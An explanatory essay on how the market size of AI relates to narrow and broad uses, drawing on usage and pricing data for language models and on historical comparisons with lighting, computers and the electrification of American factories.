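# Narrow and General-Purpose Uses and the Market Size of AI, Compared with Electricity, Computers and the Internet

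## What market size measures and how narrow uses differ from general ones

The market for artificial intelligence (AI) is what people, firms and governments pay in a year for AI systems and the services built on them. Forecasts of its eventual size differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about where the money will come from. Some expect most of it to come from a few narrow, valuable uses, such as writing software or discovering drugs, while others expect it to be spread over a very large number of tasks, most of them unremarkable, in nearly every industry. Electricity, computers and the internet are the usual comparisons because each served a few purposes before it served many.

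Both answers appear in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI. The essay links the "few uses" answer to Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. On this view, AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D). The essay supports the other answer, arguing that most of a researcher's tasks require abilities such as acting independently and staying coherent over long stretches of work. An AI with all of those abilities could do most other jobs too, and those jobs are together worth far more than research.

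That argument concerns AI that can do a researcher's entire job. There could still be an earlier period when AI does a few kinds of work very well and earns most of its money from them. The argument is also about value rather than sales. A drug found with AI might be worth billions to patients but earn the AI's seller a few thousand dollars in fees.

### Spending, profit, value added and benefit

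Market size is yearly spending on a technology. If the technology has $n$ uses, and buyers in use $i$ purchase a quantity $q_i$ at a price $p_i$, then market size is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i q_i$$

The number of uses, $n$, is the technology's breadth. The spending in one use, $p_i q_i$, is the depth of that use. Market size therefore equals breadth times average depth. A long list of things AI can do is not evidence of market size without figures for what buyers spend on each. Sellers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, often charge by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. A use that consumes many tokens can be deep even at a low price per token.

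Totals also depend on where in the supply chain one counts. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. Nvidia, the chip designer, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, who builds it into a server and sells that to an American data centre for $50,000. The three sales total $100,000, although there is only one chip and the data centre spent $50,000. Value added avoids this double counting. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines it as an industry's sales minus the goods and services the industry uses up in production. The sum of value added across all industries is gross domestic product (GDP). In the example, the contractors add $10,000, Nvidia $30,000 and the server maker $10,000, which equals the $50,000 the data centre paid.

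Even so, official GDP can miss much of what an AI boom adds. US buyers take ownership of Nvidia's chips abroad, so US statisticians deduct a chip's full $50,000 price as an import but don't record Nvidia's $30,000 of design work as an export. Epoch AI estimated the resulting error at about 0.3 percentage points of US growth in the year to mid-2026. A small effect on measured GDP is therefore poor evidence that the market for AI is small.

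Totals for AI services can also count the same money more than once. A firm may pay for a coding assistant, whose maker pays a model developer, who rents computers from a cloud company. Adding up all three sellers' revenue counts some of the firm's money three times. A total for a single layer is safer, as long as the reader knows which layer it covers. For instance, the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026). That figure covers computing, not users' payments for AI, and part of the computing goes into developing models that have no customers yet.

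Profit is what remains of revenue after all costs. In BEA's example, a kayak maker pays for materials, energy, wages and taxes, and keeps the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that leading AI companies' revenue has grown at historically fast rates, but their computing costs have also climbed steeply. The benefit to users is a separate measure. The same report estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were gaining $172 billion a year from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), far more than the technology's US revenue. A forecast of an enormous AI economy may therefore be compatible with a forecast of modest AI sales, because the two can measure different things.

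### What makes a technology general

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use (pervasiveness), that keeps improving (potential for technical improvement), and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it (innovational complementarities). The definition and these terms come from *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg.

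A technology's pervasiveness depends on a generic function, a single operation that many products need. For the steam engine, and later the electric motor, this function was continuous rotary motion. For electronics it is binary logic. For example, a mechanical clock slows its motion with gears, which can have any size and any number of teeth, while a digital clock uses a chain of identical circuits, each of which halves the speed. Computers contain the same circuits, so manufacturers can make these circuits in huge volumes. They become so cheap that they are economical even where the digital version takes many more steps than the mechanical one.

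Improvement means that the function gets cheaper or better every year, which draws in more sectors. Innovational complementarity means that an advance in the general technology makes it more worthwhile for users to invent things, and their inventions make the next advance more worthwhile. Banks, for example, were among the earliest users of mainframe computers, but a mainframe on its own did little for them. They wrote most of the software for processing transactions themselves and changed their procedures to suit it. Each better mainframe made that work more valuable, and each bank with working software became a customer for a better mainframe. Economists call the users' part of this process "co-invention".

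In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's formal model, however, the maker of a general technology and its users each collect only part of the return on their own inventions, because some of the gain goes to the other side. If they deal only as buyers and sellers at arm's length, both will invent "too little, too late". The technology may then reach fewer uses than would be worth serving, and reach them later.

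Generative AI probably qualifies as a general-purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, found suggestive evidence that it meets the three criteria, none of which involves revenue. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), an OECD working paper, came to much the same view. Baily and colleagues' examples of follow-on inventions include the chat interface of ChatGPT and software agents that handle medical paperwork. Their evidence of improvement includes faster hardware, such as a $299 graphics chip from 2024 that did about fifty times as many calculations per second as a $349 one from 2007. They focus on productivity. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth only until its market is saturated, whereas a general-purpose technology keeps restarting the process.

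### Generality, breadth of use and spread of revenue

Discussions of AI often conflate three things that don't always go together. Generality is the range of tasks the technology could do. Breadth of use is the range of tasks people actually use it for. Spread of revenue is how evenly their spending is divided among those tasks.

Some of the confusion comes from the definition of a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg write in one place that many sectors use such a technology and in another that many can use it. Their later wording, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb quote in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, is "potential for pervasive use". Baily and colleagues instead require wide adoption.

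A technology's potential can go unused for years, because co-invention is expensive and sometimes fails. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals without a large local pool of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, and had seen little benefit.

It is hard to measure how broadly AI is actually used. The US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 per cent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the samples, because the Census survey represents all American firms, most of them small, while large corporations weigh heavily in McKinsey's. Workers' answers depend just as much on the question. Half of American workers told the pollster Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at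 work, but only 13 per cent used it daily, so use was broad but not very deep. Early commercial AI showed the opposite pattern, and Bresnahan (2024) describes it as "narrow but extremely profitable" in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*.

Patents show that a technology can have many uses and still be concentrated in a few. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* summarises the OECD's count of generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023, which covers more than twenty-one areas of application. Software has 32,780 of the patents, and the life and medical sciences have 5,994. These counts indicate where inventors expect uses, but they are only a loose guide to where buyers spend.

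### Three markets of the same size

Suppose three technologies each earn 100 a year. A single-use technology earns all of it from one use. An even technology earns 1 from each of 100 uses. A lopsided technology earns 60 from one use and the remaining 40 in equal amounts from 99 others.

A plain count of uses gives 1, 100 and 100, and so treats the even and the lopsided technology as alike. The effective number of uses separates them. It is one divided by the sum of the squared revenue shares $s_i$:

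$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2}$$

The single-use technology has one share of 1, so $N = 1$. In the even technology, each of the hundred uses has a share of 0.01, and the square of each share is 0.0001. The squares sum to 0.01, so $N = 100$. In the lopsided technology, the main use contributes $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The other 99 uses have shares of about 0.004 each, and their squares add less than 0.002 in total. The sum is about 0.362, so $N$ is about 2.8. Although this technology has a hundred uses, its revenue is about as concentrated as if it had three equal ones. It would lose 60 per cent of its sales if its main use disappeared, while the even technology would lose 1 per cent if any one of its uses did.

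All three markets are the same size. Multiplying every payment in any of them by ten would also leave $N$ unchanged. Breadth and size are therefore logically independent. If they have tended to grow together, some mechanism must have connected them. A falling price might have made more uses worth paying for, or one group of users might have paid for equipment that others could share. Whether such a mechanism was at work, and how strongly, is an empirical question for each technology.

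The effective number can also greatly understate how much a technology's uses have broadened. If the single-use technology gains 99 new uses that earn 0.4 each, its market grows by about 40 per cent and its count of uses rises from 1 to 100, but $N$ rises only from 1 to about 2.

### How finely to divide the uses

These calculations depend on how uses are listed, and there is no single correct list. If the lopsided technology's main use is listed as "coding", someone else could replace it with ten programming tasks, such as "writing tests" and "fixing errors", each with a 6 per cent share. Spending would be unchanged, but the largest share would fall from 60 per cent to 6, and the effective number of uses would rise from 2.8 to about 27.

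Data on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, have this problem. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations from November 2025 using O*NET, a standard American catalogue of jobs and their tasks. Computer and mathematical work, most of it coding, was the largest occupational group, with 34 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. But the largest single task, correcting errors in software, made up only 6 per cent, and the top ten of more than 3,000 tasks together made up 24 per cent. If we take shares of conversations as a rough substitute for shares of revenue, the effective number of occupational groups is at most about 7, because the largest group had 34 per cent and the second-largest, education, had 15 per cent. The effective number of tasks is above 40, because no task outside the top ten can have had more than about 2 per cent.

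The trend also depends on whether we count individual tasks or broader kinds of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that by February 2026 the top ten tasks had fallen to 19 per cent of use, while coding as a whole still made up 35 per cent. Use was spreading out across tasks, even though coding kept its share.

Coding loses its lead when use is sorted by what Claude produces. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), conversational answers and written documents each made up about a third of outputs, and code and technical work about a sixth. By occupation, computer and mathematical work was still roughly 30 per cent of use. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the count of outputs excluded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

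Shares of conversations also don't translate directly into shares of revenue. Among work conversations in Anthropic's June data, those about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many, a ratio of at least fifteen to one. Where customers pay by the token, a modest share of conversations can therefore bring in a large share of revenue. Under a flat monthly subscription, revenue depends much less on token use.

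Companies report revenue by product, but this doesn't reliably show how much comes from each use, because a product can outgrow the use its makers had in mind. OpenAI built Codex for software development, but Codex revenue no longer comes only from coding. Its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found the fastest growth outside the original audience of software developers.

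How finely to divide uses of AI depends on the question. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking the automation of AI research, describes the standard task descriptions as too vague. It lists more than sixty tasks, splitting one wherever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. That rule suits a forecast of automation, but a more useful test for market size is whether demand for two tasks rises and falls together. If a seller who lost customers for one would probably lose them for the other, the two belong to the same use. Fixing errors and writing tests probably belong to the same use, since the same programmers need both and can buy them in one subscription, while coding and drafting contracts probably don't. A narrow use in this sense is one application, or a small group of similar ones, in one kind of work or one industry, so coding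 is a single narrow use however many tasks it contains.

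## How falling prices bring in new uses

A falling price is the simplest way for a market to become both broader and larger. Every use of a technology has a highest price at which it is worthwhile. When the price drops, existing uses continue, and uses that were too expensive become worthwhile. Whether sellers then earn more in total depends on how many new uses there are and how much of the technology each one requires.

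Suppose a technology has three possible uses. Buyers for use A want 10 units at any price up to 100. Buyers for use B want 200 units at any price up to 10, and buyers for use C want 5,000 units at any price up to 1.

| Price | Units bought | Total spending | Spending if A were the only use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 210 | 2,100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5,210 | 5,210 | 10 |

The first price cut reduces sellers' revenue from use A by 900, but use B brings in 2,000. The second cut reduces revenue from A and B by 1,890, but use C brings in 5,000. If A were the only use, the same two cuts would shrink the market by 99 per cent. The market for a narrow technology can therefore shrink as the technology gets cheaper, even though buyers are better off because those in use A end up paying 10 for something worth 1,000 to them.

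At a price of 1, use C accounts for 96 per cent of spending, so revenue is concentrated even though all of the market's growth came from new uses.

The table leaves out the prices in between, where total spending falls. At a price of 11, buyers in use B still stay away, and spending is only 110. One more small cut would raise spending to 2,100, but someone who had seen only the fall from 100 to 11 would conclude that lower prices were shrinking the market. Spending changes more gradually in real markets because buyers within a use differ in what they will pay, but there can still be wide price gaps between one group of uses and the next.

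### The condition for spending to grow

The price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Economists often write it with a minus sign, because price and quantity move in opposite directions, but only its size matters for spending. If the elasticity is constant, the quantity $Q$ and total spending $M$ depend on the price $p$ as follows, where $k$ is a constant that sets the scale of demand:

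$$Q = k\,p^{-\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad M = pQ = k\,p^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

As the price falls, spending rises if $\varepsilon$ is above one and shrinks if it is below one. After a tenfold fall in price, an elasticity of 1.5 roughly triples spending, while an elasticity of 0.5 cuts it to about a third. For spending to rise after a small price cut, quantity must grow by a larger percentage than the price falls. For large cuts it is safer to think in multiples. If the price halves, quantity must more than double. In the example above, the first tenfold price cut raises quantity 21-fold, an average elasticity of about 1.3.

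The "Jevons paradox" depends on the same condition. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase coal consumption.

The price elasticity of demand can exceed one without any new uses appearing. After a price cut, existing users may buy more for the same purpose, and people who couldn't previously afford the technology may adopt it for a purpose that others already had. Some buyers may also switch from a competing supplier, which adds to one seller's revenue but not to the market's. The range of uses grows only when the technology starts to serve a new purpose, and most data on prices and quantities don't record purposes.

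### Lighting in Britain

The longest price record is for artificial light. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, combined candle prices from the accounts of Eton College, Oxford and Cambridge colleges and the navy with later statistics on gas, kerosene and electricity. They converted each fuel into lumen-hours, a measure of light. A sixty-watt incandescent bulb gives a million lumen-hours in about 1,400 hours. The amounts below are in pounds at 2000 prices, and spending is price multiplied by quantity.

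| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | £1,750 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | £1,500 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | £3,200 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | £56 | £5,400 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | £33 | £17,000 |

As light got cheaper, total spending on it in Britain rose from about £0.14 billion in 1800 to £2.6 billion in 1900. Spending was £2.8 billion in 1950 and £1.9 billion in 2000, although the price had fallen another hundredfold and Britons had become far richer.

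Some of the nineteenth-century growth came from rising incomes, so Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effects of income and price separately. They fitted a statistical model to every fifty-year period (1715 to 1765, 1716 to 1766 and so on) and, for each year, averaged the results from all the periods that included it. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, reached 1.7 in the 1860s, fell below one around 1900 and was about 0.5 by the 1930s.

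They suggest that new activities explain part of the rise. Dim light had helped people finish their household chores, but better light let them work, study and socialise after dark. Once these activities were part of everyday life, further price cuts had much less effect. This is plausible, but a total in lumen-hours doesn't separate light used for new activities, such as evening classes, from extra light for old ones. Switching between fuels can't explain the growth, because the total includes light from all of them. New buyers probably explain some of the growth, since kerosene lamps gave poorer households affordable light from the 1860s.

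The peak in the 1860s is the least reliable part of the estimate. The model implied that people bought much less light as they grew richer in the years around 1850 to 1870. Fouquet and Pearson could not explain this satisfactorily and left those income estimates out. They also accept that their elasticities may be artefacts of the method. However, the contrast between the two centuries is visible without the model. If the price and income elasticities had both been exactly one, light per person would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually grew about 220-fold in the nineteenth century and about 50-fold in the twentieth.

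Tsao and Waide proposed in 2010 that the price and income elasticities of demand for light are always close to one in size. Spending on light would then stay at a constant share of income, but in Britain it fell from 2 per cent of income in 1900 to 0.2 per cent in 2000. Electricity companies could grow beyond the lighting market because motors and household appliances also needed power. Lighting's share of British electricity use fell from about 60 per cent to 14 per cent over the same century.

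### Computers

Demand for computers is harder to estimate, because a machine from 1960 and one from 1980 are hardly the same product. The economist Gregory Chow addressed this in *Technological Change and the Demand for Computers* (1967) by adjusting prices for features such as speed and memory. Later studies with quality-adjusted prices suggest that the elasticity for computers changed over time, as it did for lighting. Tam (1996), in *Dynamic Price Elasticity and the Diffusion of Mainframe Computing*, found this for American organisations' adoption of mainframes between 1955 and 1984. Tam and Hui (1999), in *Price elasticity and the growth of computer spending*, fitted four models to computer spending over the same years, and the elasticity varied in three of them.

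Bayoumi and Haacker compared 41 countries from 1992 to 1999 in *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT* (2002). They combined an industry association's spending figures with American quality-adjusted prices, converted at exchange rates. They estimated a price elasticity of demand of about 1.3 for computer hardware and 0.9 for telecommunications equipment. American computer prices fell by about two-thirds between 1995 and 2000. A fall of that size raises spending by about 40 per cent if the elasticity is 1.3, but reduces it by about 10 per cent if the elasticity is 0.9.

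Their method removes any rise in demand that all countries shared in a given year. They did this because a computer becomes more useful as more people own one and learn what computers can do. But if firms everywhere took up e-mail in the same year, the method would remove that extra demand too. If low prices made such new uses possible, the figure of 1.3 may understate the long-run effect of cheaper computers. Bayoumi and Haacker's estimates from American and French national accounts lack this adjustment and range from about 1.5 to 1.8. New uses may account for part of the difference, though the underlying data differ as well.

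Economists disagreed about whether new uses were still adding to demand for computers. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that the demand curve had hardly moved, and that cheaper computing had mostly led people to buy more of it for much the same purposes, with quickly diminishing returns. But the returns depend on which uses are counted, since a faster processor improves speech recognition a great deal and word processing only a little. People did find large uses for computers that the makers had not foreseen, but an elasticity of demand can't show how much of the growth in sales came from those uses.

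A single product's demand elasticity can be high even if the whole market barely grows, because a product that gets cheaper takes buyers from its nearest competitors. *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry* presents a method for personal computers that treats differences in quality as distances between models.

### Prices of language models

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen far faster than the price of light or computing did. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about a thousand in two years. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* gives a much smaller fall for this class of model, about 90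 per cent in its first 16 months. The shorter period explains some of the gap. Demirer and colleagues also tracked the lowest price on offer, which may be for a model that few people use.

The average price buyers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens for text sent to a model and between about $2 and $4 for text the model produced. But buyers kept moving to better models. On an index of benchmark results, the score of the model that processed the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year. The 2026 journal version of the study, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this with personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their capabilities grew enormously.

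It is therefore unclear which price to use when estimating demand. The price per token was flat and so cannot explain the growth in sales, but the price per unit of ability fell steeply and could explain it. The second measure is closer to what buyers care about, but it needs a reliable unit of ability, and Demirer and colleagues warn that one point on the index may not mean the same thing at different levels. Some uses may also have begun because models became good enough, rather than cheap enough.

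Customers pay very different prices for different uses. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Demirer and colleagues interpret such gaps as differences in willingness to pay. But the price paid is only a lower limit on what a use is worth, and customers with legal work may have paid little because a cheap model was good enough.

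Such differences between uses can also help keep total spending up. The earlier example assumed a single price for everyone. If sellers could charge 100 in use A, 10 in use B and 1 in use C, total spending would be 8,000 rather than 5,210. The Toulouse School of Economics' model predicts a partial version of this, in which users with low-value tasks choose cheap open models (which anyone with suitable computers can run) and those with high-value tasks stay with premium ones. On OpenRouter, open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of token use in December 2025.

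### Demand for language models

Several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used this to estimate the price elasticity of demand while holding the model's quality constant. They compared each company's daily token sales as prices changed and found that a 1 per cent price cut was associated with about 1.1 per cent more tokens sold. The standard error was 0.22, so the true figure could easily be slightly below one.

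Most of this response probably comes from customers who were buying the same model elsewhere and switched to the company that cut its price. OpenRouter's software can also send requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is smaller, and that a general price cut would probably reduce total spending in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, because firms need time to decide where to use language models. Responses to daily price changes can't reveal a use that takes a year to build, just as the fall from 100 to 11 in the example did not reveal use B.

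A new model may attract new demand or take it from older models. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that launches differ widely in this respect, and the later study examines several in detail. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seems to have added to total demand. Grok Code Fast 1, from Elon Musk's xAI, seems to have done the same, since it gained a large share within a week while use of other leading models continued on its earlier trend.

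Even these two launches are weak evidence that AI spread to new uses. Grok Code Fast 1 was a programming model, and programming was already the largest use on OpenRouter, so its launch probably expanded an existing use. Some of the added tokens also brought in little or no money from users, because a popular coding application offered the model for free.

Total spending has grown quickly despite the fall in prices. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to generative models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. The analyst Azeem Azhar, interviewed in *Full Transcript*, put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reported that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to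 spend $2,068 in 2026, or about $280 billion across the private sector. Azhar counted only generative AI, while the Atlanta Fed extrapolated from firms' plans for AI investment in general, so their totals are not comparable.

This growth is consistent with a long-run elasticity above one, but larger budgets and better models could have produced it without any response to price. The totals also don't show what the money was spent on. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex had spread beyond software developers, which is more direct evidence of new uses. But Codex was also becoming more capable, so lower prices may have contributed little to its spread.

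## How electricity grew from lighting to motors and household use

When light became cheaper, people found more uses for it. New uses also made electricity cheaper, because a power company could use the same generator to light lamps in the evening and drive motors by day, without buying another. American power companies began with lighting, then added street railways and factory motors, and later sold large amounts of power for household appliances.

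### Lighting and street railways

The first electric light to sell widely was the arc lamp, which sends current across a gap between two carbon rods. It was much too bright for most rooms, but it suited streets and large halls. The incandescent bulb then brought electric light into offices, shops and homes. In September 1882 Thomas Edison's company opened Pearl Street Station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the station could power about 7,200 lamps, but a month after it opened, its 59 customers were using only about 400. It was not profitable at first, but it had more than 500 customers by 1884.

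Twenty years later, central stations still earned most of their income from lighting. Their income in 1902 was $85.7 million, of which 82 per cent came from lighting (52 per cent from incandescent lamps and 30 per cent from arc lamps) and 12 per cent from motors, according to the census figures in *Central Electric Light And Power Stations United States*. If all lighting counts as one use, the effective number of uses was about 1.5.

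These figures understate transport, because many street railways generated their own power, and their spending on generators and coal didn't count as electricity sales. In 1890 railways that didn't run on steam were almost all in urban districts, and the census summary reprinted by Hopkins and Bond in *Street And Electric Railways In The United States 1902* attributes their later spread to electricity. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), by the energy analyst Warren Devine, reports that railways, mines, farms and service businesses together had 1,292 megawatts of generating capacity in 1902, slightly more than the power companies' 1,211. Factories had another 482. Railways probably owned much of the 1,292 megawatts, so transport may have rivalled lighting as a use of electricity.

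### How daytime customers made evening light cheaper

Because electricity is expensive to store, a power company must own enough generators for its busiest hour. The load factor, which is average output divided by peak output, measures how fully the company uses them. A plant that served only lamps and ran at full capacity for five hours every evening would have a load factor of 5/24, or about 21 per cent. If factory motors also used its full capacity for ten hours during the day, the load factor would rise to 15/24, or 62.5 per cent.

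The cost of a kilowatt-hour, the energy a one-kilowatt machine uses in an hour, is

$$c = \frac{K}{8760\,L} + f$$

where $K$ is the yearly capital cost per kilowatt of peak output, $L$ is the load factor, $f$ is the cost of fuel and other running expenses per kilowatt-hour, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

If capital costs $36.50 a year per kilowatt and running expenses are 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, supplying only lamps adds 2 cents of capital cost to each kilowatt-hour, for a total of 3 cents. Supplying motors as well cuts the capital cost per kilowatt-hour by two-thirds, to 0.67 cents, and the total to 1.67 cents.

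A company whose average cost is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour can still gain by selling to a factory owner who will pay at most 2 cents. The generators would otherwise stand idle, so each extra kilowatt-hour costs the company only 1 cent. The motors use 3.65 million kilowatt-hours a year, so at a price of 2 cents they contribute $36,500 beyond the running cost of supplying them, which equals the entire capital cost of the plant. The company could keep the price of light at 3 cents and take the gain as profit, or cut the price of light to as little as 1 cent without making a loss.

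The saving depends heavily on when the lamps and motors run. If they overlap at full power for just one hour a day, the company needs 2,000 kilowatts of capacity. The load factor is then only 31 per cent, and capital costs 1.33 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.67. Winter afternoons were a problem because people switched on their lights before the factories closed. Raising the load factor from 62.5 per cent to 100 per cent would save only another quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

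Edison's company encouraged the use of motors early on because they would add daytime demand to its evening lighting business at little extra cost (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). By late 1886, about 250 motors designed by Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, were running in American cities.

Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary, built a much larger business on the same idea. He took charge of the Chicago Edison Company in the early 1890s and combined small power companies and their markets into one system. He sought customers who used power outside the evening peak, and he changed how the company charged for it. Ordinary meters counted only kilowatt-hours, but in the 1890s Insull adopted a meter devised by Arthur Wright, an engineer in Brighton, England, that also recorded a customer's highest demand. Customers then paid a high rate for the first part of their use, which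 covered the cost of the generators kept ready for them, and a much lower rate for the rest.

In the example above, a customer who draws one kilowatt for an hour a day, at the peak, costs 11 cents per kilowatt-hour to serve, while one who draws the same kilowatt for ten hours a day costs 2 cents. At a single price between the two, the second customer would have good reason to buy a steam engine instead. Wright's meter still didn't show whether a customer's peak coincided with everyone else's, and Insull negotiated separate contracts with the largest buyers. He offered street railways rates low enough to persuade them to stop generating their own power. Devine's figures suggest that the same thing happened across the country. The generating capacity owned by railways, mines, farms and service businesses fell from 3,327 megawatts in 1912 to 1,398 in 1929, while that of the power companies rose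 from 5,163 to 29,828.

National figures suggest a smaller gain from better timing than the worked example does. Central stations produced 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 5.9 billion in 1907, according to *Electric Plants in the United States*, a newspaper summary of the census. By Devine's capacity figures, that was about 24 per cent of what the generators could have produced running non-stop in 1902, and 25 per cent in 1907. By 1937, electricity sold to customers was about 32 per cent of what the generators could have produced. Load factors would be higher, because companies also kept spare generators. An increase from 24 to 32 per cent lowers capital cost per unit by about a quarter, which can't account for most of the long fall in the cost of power.

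Better and larger machines lowered costs more than spreading demand across the day did. Steam turbines cost less per unit of capacity than steam engines, and their cost advantage grew with size. Their share of power companies' capacity rose from 10 per cent in 1902 to 68 per cent in 1927. The efficiency of generation more than quadrupled between 1905 and 1955. However, a large turbine pays for itself only if there is enough demand within reach of its wires. A company that supplied lamps, streetcars and factories reached that level of demand sooner than one that sold only light, so varied uses also lowered costs by making larger turbines worthwhile.

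### Rebuilding factories around the motor

Factories were the largest new market, but they had to change a great deal before electricity was worth much more to them than steam. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts beneath the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if only one machine was in use. According to estimates collected by Devine, turning the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's output. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

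From 1883, some factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the rest of their equipment. Printers and textile makers were early buyers because they needed clean, steady power. Small workshops also stood to gain, because a small steam engine burned about five times as much coal per unit of power as a large one, while small motors were nearly as efficient as large ones. Large mills had less reason to switch unless they could get cheap hydroelectric power from a distant river.

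In the 1890s engineers began to divide factory machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops, and managers could stop one shop without stopping the others. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so this saving lowered total cost by less than 1 per cent.

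The third arrangement, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor. It looked wasteful because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to meet its machine's peak load, whereas a shared motor only had to cover the group's average load plus a margin. The factory's demand on the power station didn't rise to match, since the machines still rarely all ran at full power at once.

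In return, they got much more output. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised reports from factories that had adopted electric driving. Output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker had helped found a company that made motors, so these figures may be too high, but even a quarter of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal.

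Most of the gain came from redesigning the building and the flow of work. Once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of production, so workers spent less time moving materials. Overhead cranes could travel where belts had been in the way. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafting, and some new buildings had skylights. Operators could control a machine's speed more precisely, and a broken motor stopped one machine rather than a whole room. A factory could also expand without rebuilding its shafts.

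All this required co-invention by factory owners and machine makers. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers adapted 30 per cent of their product lines to unit drive, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Power companies did some of this work too. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and provide engineering and installation free of charge. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, users invent too little because part of the gain goes to the supplier. Detroit Edison addressed this problem by paying for some of its users' inventing and recovering the money through sales of power.

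### The delay before productivity rose

Devine's figures show that motors took over slowly and that the large productivity gains came late. The productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Motors' share of factories' mechanical power | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
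| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous by comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, also report that motors' share rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Their figures and Devine's both draw on Richard DuBoff's research, so they don't confirm each other independently. David and Wright find that American manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital used for about three decades, but more than 5 per cent a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

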